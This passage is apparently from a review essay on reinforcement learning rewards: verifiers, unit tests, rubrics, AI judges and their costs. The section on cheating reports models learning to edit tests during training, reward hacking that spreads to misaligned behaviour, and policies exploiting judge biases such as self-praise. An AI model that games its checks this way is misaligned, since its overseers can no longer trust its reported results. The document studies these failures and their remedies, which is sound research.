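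All of these explanations involve drawing out something the model already had. RLVR can therefore work with very few problems when the model has an ability but doesn't use it reliably. It still takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues generated 1,024 responses to their one problem at every step, for well over a thousand steps. The evidence that a few problems are enough is much weaker for long coding tasks, where 280 problems were not enough for one team and Cognition thought it worth tripling its supply.

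### Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances

Gupta and Joshi found that answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct responses, while unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong ones.

In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86–93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept just 35–58%. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Most of these differed from the answer key in language, formatting or notation, as when a model writes "0.5" and the key has "1/2". Small settings greatly affect how many correct answers a checker accepts. Four configurations of popular checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

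Unit tests tend to accept some incorrect programs because they try only some of the possible inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 19–29%. In a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated search found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect for 28.5% of the tasks. It found one on the first try for 18.4%. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports strengthening the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

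These tendencies depend on what the check examines and who wrote it. In one project, 61.9% of the replacement tests that language models wrote for weak coding tasks were defective because they rejected the reference patch. The proof checker Lean can establish that a proof is valid for a formal statement, but a person or model still has to translate the original problem into that statement. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof may answer a different and perhaps trivial question.

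### Errors that a model can learn

Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong responses that a check accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct responses that it rejects. If the mistakes are random, a correct response earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, correct responses earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so $J$, the difference, is 0.7. Training still favors correct responses, but about 70% as strongly as it would with an error-free checker. At $J = 0$ the reward doesn't distinguish correct responses from wrong ones, and below zero training favors wrong responses.

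Models can learn even when many rewards are randomly wrong. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%. In other experiments, errors that would otherwise only have delayed learning caused a permanent loss in performance when training had a fixed budget or a KL penalty.

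A consistent mistake can do far more damage. Suppose a model solves 20% of its problems, and the check also accepts any response with an irrelevant feature that appears in 1% of responses. At first the check is wrong on fewer than 1% of responses. But a response with the feature always gets a reward of 1, while the others average 0.2, so training makes the feature more common. Eventually nearly every response has it, so every attempt in a group passes, all the advantages are zero, and nothing pushes the model back towards solving the problems. A random mistake can't have this effect, because it rewards a different wrong response each time.

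*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) uses arithmetic tasks to test the effects of deliberately faulty checks. Consistently rejecting some correct answers had much the same effect as random noise. Consistently accepting some wrong answers sometimes stopped the model from improving and sometimes made its accuracy collapse, and the check's overall error rate did not determine which. According to Gupta and Joshi, one faulty check in these experiments reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct check, and another left it stuck at 64.3%. A third fault would have earned the model a reward only half the time, and the model never exploited it.

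*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak test suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it every time. The one training study of natural gaps in tests in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis is fairly reassuring. Weak tests on short programming problems inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on separate problems hardly changed, and wrong acceptances did not increase over 800 steps. Perhaps each gap was specific to its own problem, so the model found no trick that worked across many of them.

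Rejecting correct answers is less dangerous than accepting wrong ones, but still worth fixing. In one experiment, correcting the wrong rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. Using a small model to recheck answers that the rules reject added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased training time by only 6%. This brings back some of the risk of using an AI judge, which is more likely than the rules to accept a wrong answer.

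### Cheating on the tests

The most damaging errors arise when the model can interfere with the check. A coding agent needs permission to edit files and run commands, which may give it access to the tests or the program that scores them. The logs in *What Broke & Why* recorded attempts to tamper with the environment, even though the researchers had cut it off from the internet.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which eight models could alter the tests during reinforcement learning. Two of them learned to cheat, and their real performance stopped improving. The researchers also first fine-tuned six models on demonstrations, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Cheating peaked at 80–90% of attempts. In another study, Phi-4-mini ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems.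 Models learn to cheat most easily when they rarely succeed honestly, which is another reason to avoid tasks that are far too hard for them.

Learning to cheat may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* describes a 2025 experiment in which Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks such as poetry and simple coding. The models then fantasized about establishing dictatorships and encouraged harmful actions. The essay also discusses a November 2025 study of reward hacking in which Anthropic found it could stop this kind of spread by changing what the training prompt told the model about the hacking. This remedy, known as inoculation, does not make the tests harder to cheat. The essay's explanation for why it stops the spread is that a model infers from its training what sort of character it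 is supposed to be, and a different prompt leads to a different inference.

Other remedies try to prevent the cheating.

| Remedy | Result reported by Gupta and Joshi |
|---|---|
| Strengthening the graders for AI agents | Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no loss of real success |
| Repairing coding tasks automatically | 9 of 11 vulnerable tasks fixed, for $3.60 |
| Filtering demonstrations by real performance | Models no longer picked up cheating from them |
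| Reducing the reward when the model's internal activity indicated a shortcut | Phi-4-mini's cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and its solved problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0% |

Repairing the environment looks like the most efficient fix, since it removes the opportunity to cheat and takes little work per task. But a developer has to repeat the work for every environment and can fix only the weaknesses it finds. Most of these results also come from a single task or a few small models. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and none examined training on long tasks with coding agents, where cheating may matter most.

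### What passing the tests leaves out

In 2024, OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified by paying engineers to review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three reviewers for each, and keeping the best 500. It stopped reporting scores on them in February 2026, after it audited 138 that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 (59.4%). At least 16% of the full set is therefore faulty.

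Some tests required details that nobody had asked for. One imported a function by a name that the issue never mentioned, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. The SymPy task had a different fault, because the developers had fixed three issues at once and written tests for all of them, but the description covered only the missing root. Models often fixed the missing root and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

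The audit covered only problems that a strong model kept failing, where wrong rejections should be most common, so its result need not conflict with the finding that tests mostly accept wrong code. The same test suite can easily have both faults. It might require a particular function name but not check whether the function handles unusual inputs.

OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could recall the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the tasks. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Developers write tests to check their own change while they still remember the discussion, so the tests are often poor specifications for someone who sees only the issue. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench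 Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

Better tests would still leave out much of what makes code good. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard, whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects worked with Cognition on 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. A change that fails any of their required criteria scores zero, and the other criteria add to the score.

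In one task, the model had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same as if every line had gone through the function, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends its text, only the first line of the warning would go to the new place. The maintainer had required the function to be used throughout, so the model failed the task.

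Programs can check parts of this standard. FrontierCode limits which files a patch may change and how large the patch may be. It also runs the model's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, since a test that passes on the broken code has not detected the bug. A language model adapts the reference tests to each solution before they run, so that good patches are not rejected over details such as names. An AI judge assesses readability and fit with the project's conventions. The task authors also test their own criteria by trying to write a lazy solution that passes and a valid one that fails.

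Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts more weight on thoroughness. If an issue reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code, the model should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The benchmark also gives some evidence of whether gains from pass-or-fail training carry over to a stricter standard. SWE-2 scored 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3, the model it started from, on the previous version of FrontierCode, and 6.2 points higher on the stricter new version. But SWE-2's own score fell from 50.0% to 23.9% between the two versions, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell only from 54.6% to 45.5%.

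## Rubrics applied by an AI judge

The AI judge in FrontierCode covers only what the tests miss. A contract or an answer to a medical question usually can't be tested by running a program, so a judge has to do nearly all of the checking. A rubric gives the judge a series of specific questions to answer, instead of leaving the judge to decide what makes a good response.

### From criteria to a score

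The judge marks each criterion as met ($z_j = 1$) or not met ($z_j = 0$). The reward is the sum of the weights $w_j$ of the criteria met, divided by the total positive weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula. Faults have negative weights, which lower the sum but don't enter the denominator. A unit test is the simplest case, with one criterion and a weight of 1.

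Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for grading mark-ups of a services contract that doesn't limit the client's liability or say how much notice either side must give to end it. Two mark-ups might score as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Mark-up A | Mark-up B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the uncapped liability | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Drafts a cap | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Flags the missing notice period | 3 | No | Yes |
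| Explains the changes clearly | 1 | Yes | No |
| Invents a clause | −2 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 10/13 | 10/13 |

Both mark-ups score 0.77, so reinforcement learning would treat them as equally good. A lawyer who thinks citing a non-existent clause is far worse than missing a notice period should have set a bigger penalty. With a penalty of −6 instead of −2, mark-up B would score 6/13, or 0.46. Because each verdict is a yes or a no, B loses the same two points whether it invents one clause or ten.

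*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for each fault a response avoids, and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Both mark-ups then score 12/15, and a blank page scores 2/15 instead of 0. For responses to a single prompt, this only shifts and rescales the scores, so the advantages in GRPO stay the same. But results from papers that use different formulas are hard to compare. One model scored 0.21 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, with the first formula and 0.47 with the second.

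With either formula, a strength can make up for a fault. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, limit this when training a model to build web applications. An application with invalid code scores 0, and one that would fail to run scores 0.1. The rest receive a rubric score between 0.2 and 1, depending on which requirements they violate and how badly. A lawyer could likewise give 0 to any mark-up that invents a clause, whatever its merits.

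The judge in this system also identifies the lines of code responsible for each violation. When an application scores below its group's average, the training step penalizes those lines up to three times as heavily as the others. With all these changes, the model's pass rate on MiniAppBench, a test of interactive applications, rose by 14.4 points to 41.25%.

### HealthBench and the accuracy of judges

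HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a prominent set of expert-written rubrics. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Mahmoud and colleagues quote one criterion that rewards advising the user to speak to a health professional and another that penalizes listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal.

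OpenAI designed HealthBench to test models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. To check the judge, physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched them with a macro-F1 of about 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Macro-F1 averages how accurately the judge identifies met criteria and how accurately it identifies unmet ones. If physicians marked 80% of criteria as met, a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 80% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.44.

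Physicians don't fully agree with one another either. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians each made 82,500 decisions about the same responses. The groups agreed poorly (a macro-F1 below 0.6) in more than 28% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, compared with only 5–7% for the three models with the highest agreement. Some of a judge's apparent errors are therefore cases where two physicians would also disagree.

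### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics of this kind to train a model. They gathered about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. GPT-4o used the reference answers to write a rubric for each medical question, and o3-mini did the same for science. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, and the models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

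One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the calculated full dose is 780 units, but the recommended starting dose is only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric lists the dose formula and the recommendation of 150 as essential, and the reason for starting low as important.

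The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses to each question and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tried two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula adds the marks using fixed weights, from 1.0 for an essential criterion to 0.3 for an optional one. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single score from 1 to 10.

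They compared these with a judge that scored responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric, a judge that scored them on the same scale against the reference answer, and a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", for every question. Implicit aggregation did best overall. In relative terms, it beat the judge without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its lead over the judge with a reference answer was small. The generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question.

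Rubrics also made weaker judges more useful, and they helped the smallest judges most. When the researchers repeated the training with judges of different sizes, the resulting policies scored 0.250 to 0.279 with rubrics and 0.220 to 0.254 without them.

For the HealthBench result, GPT-4o-mini both provided the rewards and graded the final answers, so some of the gain may come from learning what this judge gives credit for. The gain on multiple-choice questions, which mostly avoids this problem, is much smaller.

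Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so has an interest in showing that rubrics work. But their finding that model-written rubrics can match human-written ones hardly helps a company that supplies human experts. Mahmoud and colleagues, who documented serious failures of the method, also work at Scale AI, and three people co-wrote both papers.

### Checklists drawn from the request

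A simpler kind of rubric lists what the user asked for. For *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each item is a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100. For a request to write a sentence with the word "dense", one question is whether the text contains the word and another is whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence.

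The researchers first showed the model several responses of varying quality and asked it to list the ways a response could fail. The resulting checklists were more objective than ones the model wrote from the instruction alone, and they led to better policies.

The same large model then scored each response from 0 to 100 on every item, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. If code could check an item exactly, such as whether the letter R appears three times, the model also wrote a short program, and the program's result counted for half of the item's score. The researchers sampled two responses to each prompt, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained the policy with DPO to prefer the response with the higher weighted score. They therefore used checklists to produce preference comparisons, whereas Gunjal and colleagues used rubric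 scores directly as rewards.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first two tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two compare its general responses with those of another model.

| Training | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
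| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The same judge did worse without a checklist, so the list itself must have helped. In one example, a user wanted a greeting translated into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and one full of fragments from other languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the other 0. The program that checked whether the text was in Spanish gave both 100, which is a good reason not to rely on programs alone.

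The paper's title overstates its results. The Skywork reward model was far better on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard, so checklists seem to be better mainly for following specific instructions. Checklists also helped less with a model that had no post-training. Starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached 55.8 on FollowBench, while checklists reached 51.7.

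In early experiments, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself, presumably because an overview can touch on every checklist item. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added one item with the maximum weight to every checklist, to check whether the response addressed the request directly, stayed on topic, and had a suitable tone.

Writing a checklist like this takes no expertise because the requirements are already in the instruction. But a client who asks for a contract review may not know that contracts should have a notice period, and a checklist drawn from the request won't check for one.

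### Who should write the rubric?

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics written by physicians with rubrics written by models. They trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had written rubrics, and tested the policies on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
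| Rubric by a model | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model that had read a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

The physicians' rubrics had an advantage because HealthBench's physicians also wrote the rubrics used in the test. It is therefore impressive that the model with a reference answer did at least as well, though its lead of 1.1 points is too small to show that its rubrics were better. The rubrics the model wrote without a reference answer were only 0.3 points ahead of giving the judge the reference answer directly. Using a more capable model to write the rubrics helped a little. Across six models, from Qwen-7B-Instruct to GPT-4o, the resulting policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%.

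An expert may therefore contribute as much by writing a good answer as by writing a rubric. The lawyer could mark up the contract once and let a model work out the criteria. Developers would still need experts, but might pay them to write answers instead of rubrics.

The reference answers behind model-written rubrics vary a lot in the expertise they contain, though. In these studies, experts wrote some and stronger models wrote others. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably emulsifiers) affect solubility. The whole reference answer is that it dissolves better in ethanol. The model turned this into seven criteria, including one that requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", so nearly everything in the rubric came from the model or the question.

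Weights mattered less in training than the contract example might suggest. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional, the policy scored 38.8%, up from 37.2% with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Perhaps responses that meet the important criteria usually meet the minor ones too, so most weightings rank them in a similar order. Weights would still matter in cases like mark-ups A and B, where a response combines real strengths with a serious fault.

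A separate rubric for every prompt isn't always necessary either. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write video scripts and compared a rubric for each request with one shared rubric for each type of video, such as 2D animation. The shared rubrics did slightly better, averaging 72.8 out of 100 against 72.0. Unlike the generic list in the medical experiment, each shared rubric summarized criteria for one narrow kind of task.

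### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric becomes less informative as the policy improves. Once every mark-up in a group finds the uncapped liability, that criterion adds 5/13 to every score and no longer affects training, like a unit test that every attempt passes. A criterion that no mark-up meets has no effect either. The number of criteria that distinguish responses can therefore shrink while the model still has plenty to learn.

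Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba and several universities, adjust the difficulty of rubric criteria during training. For each prompt, the policy writes one group of responses without seeing the rubric and another after reading it. If every response in both groups meets a criterion, a model makes it stricter. For example, "flags the missing notice period" might become "proposes a suitable notice period". If no response in either group meets a criterion, the model makes it easier, so "drafts a cap" might become "recommends a cap". Each rewritten criterion keeps its original weight in the rubric.

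A policy that meets a criterion only after reading the rubric has the ability to meet it but doesn't do so unprompted. There can be many such criteria. In an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a model's score on medical questions rose from 25% to 75% of the available reward when its prompt included the rubric. This was partly because about half of the rubric weight was for stating specific facts, so reading the rubric was much like reading the answer. To teach the policy such criteria, Zhang and colleagues use the policy with the rubric in its prompt as a teacher for the same policy without it. This is a form of the on-policy distillation that Cursor used with its hints.

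They report these averages over seven benchmarks in medicine, science and psychology:

| Model | Before training | Fixed rubrics | Changing rubrics and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.4 | 59.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.5 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

Fixed rubrics account for most of the improvement. Distillation and changing the rubrics together add a further 2.4 to 2.5 points, so either alone probably adds less. The method still matched the performance of fixed rubrics in about half as many training steps.

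Tian and colleagues change less of the rubric, replacing a criterion only when every sampled response earns full marks on it. They keep the hard criteria because these may be real requirements that the policy hasn't learned yet. GPT-5.4 compares the current responses and writes a replacement that separates them, and the judge then rescores the same responses before the training step. For the contract, if some of the new liability caps contradict the insurance clause, GPT-5.4 might add a criterion about that.

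The researchers compared replacements that reward a good quality with replacements that penalize a flaw seen in the current responses. The average scores for video scripts, over four training runs, were:

| Rubric for each request | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 71.98 |
| Replacements that reward qualities | 73.96 |
| A mixture of the two | 74.63 |
| Replacements that penalize flaws | 75.80 |

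Penalizing flaws helped with all three types of video. GPT-5.4 both revised the rubrics and graded the final scripts, which could have inflated the gains, but people who compared scripts without knowing their source also favoured the method. Updating a rubric doesn't always help, since two earlier methods adapted for this task scored below the corresponding fixed rubrics.

Changing the rubric also changes who defines success. If a model relaxes a lawyer's criterion because the policy can't meet it, the reward can go up without the policy meeting the lawyer's standard. *EvoRubric* (2026) moves further from human definitions by having the policy learn to write new criteria, which are used alongside a permanent set. Its method relies partly on agreement between judgements, which the paper acknowledges does not establish that they are correct.

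### When the judge is wrong

A rubric reward can fail in two ways. The judge might make an error that a more careful judge would catch, such as giving credit for drafting a liability cap when the mark-up only says that a cap would be a good idea. Or the judge might apply every criterion correctly to a mark-up that scores well but is bad for reasons the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish between these failures.

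To study judge errors, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics that other models had written. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics but did not influence training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

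Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Judge and subject | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak judge, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge, medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
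| Strong judge, science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The judge's reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. The model's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.277. Training with the weak judge therefore still improved the model, but less than training with the strong judge, which ended at 0.316. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in false credit.

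The panel's three judges can share a mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. But Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical experts on a separate set of about 3,200 verdicts. The unanimous panel had a macro-F1 of 0.805, the strong judge 0.802 and the weak judge 0.763. The seemingly small gap between the strong and weak judges on these fixed responses corresponded to very different results in training, where the policy had thousands of chances to find the weak judge's mistakes.

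Across all the runs, the panel unanimously found that 53,447 newly credited criteria should not have been credited. In 36.0% of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge inferred something the response never stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. Writing one requirement per criterion should therefore help with any judge. For example, "Finds the uncapped liability and drafts a cap" is easier to misgrade than two separate criteria.

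In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a judge a weakness to study how a policy finds it. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a certain feature, such as particular words, a set format, a blessing or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on eight combinations of two datasets and four features, and the policy learned to exploit the feature in six of them. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to discover.

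How soon the policy began exploiting a bias depended on how common the rewarded feature was in good responses. On instruction-following tasks, the bonus words were about as common in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began at around step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses, and exploitation began only at around step 478. A short trial run could therefore show no sign of a serious bias in the judge. Such biases can also do lasting damage. With the bonus for self-praise, the model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

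AI judges can have much cruder weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite cases in which judges that check final answers approved a response consisting of a single colon. In one training run, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy, though it costs more to run. Programs can take over criteria that involve counting or exact wording. Developers can also stop training once the real gains end, but they need some way to detect this, because the weak judge's reward never stopped rising. Repeatedly consulting a panel of leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate

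$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in those responses, with and without the rubric in the prompt. $\Delta$ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write unaided what it would write with the rubric. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. In the medical run with the weak judge, both peaked at step 250, while the judge's own reward was still climbing near the end.

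### When the rubric is wrong

A strong judge prevented the upward trend in false credit, but it didn't ensure that responses got better. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of 500 prompts when it applied the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

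The ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest what went wrong.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Responses had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They contained more claims, and more of the claims were false. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria for what a response should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% to criteria for avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

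This imbalance is easy to create by accident, because a lawyer can list the clauses that a good mark-up should fix but not everything that a bad one might get wrong. A judge that applies the services contract rubric correctly will give 11/13 to a mark-up that meets all four positive criteria and invents ten clauses, which is a higher score than the careful mark-up A gets.

The 78.4% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. The researchers told the judges that had no rubrics to pay special attention to false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. These judges also had to rate conciseness. These standards are reasonable, but they target exactly what the training had made worse. The comparison involved no physicians, and the researchers ran each training configuration only once.

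The decline was smaller on HealthBench's questions. Judges without rubrics preferred the original model on 57% of the prompts that had a clear winner, and the overall rating fell by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. But they hadn't trained the model on those rubrics, so the smaller fall in ratings more likely comes from the questions.

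The quality of the judge still mattered. With the weak judge, GPT-5.4's overall ratings of the medical model without the rubric fell by 2.26 points, compared with 0.95 with the strong judge. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31.

For the remaining problem, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to avoiding faults, adding criteria for specific faults, and updating the rubric during training. They didn't test these changes. The best evidence for them comes from the video scripts, where penalizing observed flaws worked better than rewarding additional qualities. With this approach, the expert also doesn't have to predict every fault, because the new criteria come from mistakes the policy is already making. Viswanathan and colleagues addressed a similar problem with a single general criterion, an extra checklist item for whether the response was direct and free of off-topic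 material.

Developers can also check for the problem by having experts compare responses from before and after training without seeing the rubric. A lawyer will object to ten invented clauses even if the rubric gives them too little weight.

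## Cost, human labour and the mix developers use

Paying lawyers to compare mark-ups is expensive, and cost strongly influences which data developers collect. Lambert estimates that one human preference comparison costs from $1 to more than $10, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. The gap is widening because models are getting cheaper while wages stay roughly flat.

Prices for expert work are harder to find, since labs and vendors mostly negotiate in private. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at AI labs and at startups that sell training environments. An environment is the setting in which a model works, such as a code repository or a copy of a website. Several put the price of a task with its grader at $200 to $2,000, though very complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. Labs pay four to five times as much if the seller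 agrees not to sell the work to anyone else.

An environment can cost much more than a task. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip and AI industries, reports that a copy of a website typically costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. One of Barber and Denain's sources mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack. But hundreds of tasks can share one copy. A $20,000 website used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each.

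Multiplying hours by hourly pay gives a rough cost for a single expert demonstration or rubric. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report on people who train AI models, describes a project in which workers wrote a prompt, an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each task took several hours. At $45 to $150 an hour, three hours of work would cost $135 to $450 before the vendor's margin, for both the demonstration and the rubric. More careful work costs far more. The open-source maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks spent over 40 hours on each, which would cost at least $3,400 at $86 an hour.

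| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| AI label | Under $0.01 |
| Human comparison | $1 to over $10 |
| Expert demonstration with a rubric | $135 to $450 in wages (estimate from hours and pay) |
| Task with a grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| Copy of a website | $20,000, or up to $300,000 for a complex product |

### When does a rubric pay for itself?

A developer pays for a rubric once and can use it to score many responses. *MatrixReward* (2026) gives a realistic scale for the calculation. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes training on 2,560 prompts, with eight responses to each prompt in each of three passes. That makes 24 scored responses per prompt and 61,440 in total. The cost per response is

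$$\frac{F}{n} + j + \frac{A}{N}$$

where $F$ is the price of one rubric, $n$ is the number of responses per prompt, $j$ is the cost of judging one response, $A$ is the cost of auditing the judge and $N$ is the total number of responses.

Suppose a lawyer's rubric costs $300 and the judge costs 5 cents per response, or one cent for each of five criteria. To audit the judge, a lawyer rechecks 400 of its verdicts, which is enough to estimate an error rate of around 20% to within four percentage points. At three minutes per verdict and $150 an hour, the audit costs $3,000. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak judge's errors became more common during training, so one audit at the start isn't enough, and ten would cost $30,000.

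| Source of the scores | Writing rubrics | Judging | Audits | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People compare the responses in pairs, at $5 a pair | – | $153,600 | – | $2.50 |
| Expert rubrics and an AI judge | $768,000 | $3,072 | $30,000 | $13.04 |
| Model-written rubrics, at a cent each, and an AI judge | $26 | $3,072 | $30,000 | $0.54 |

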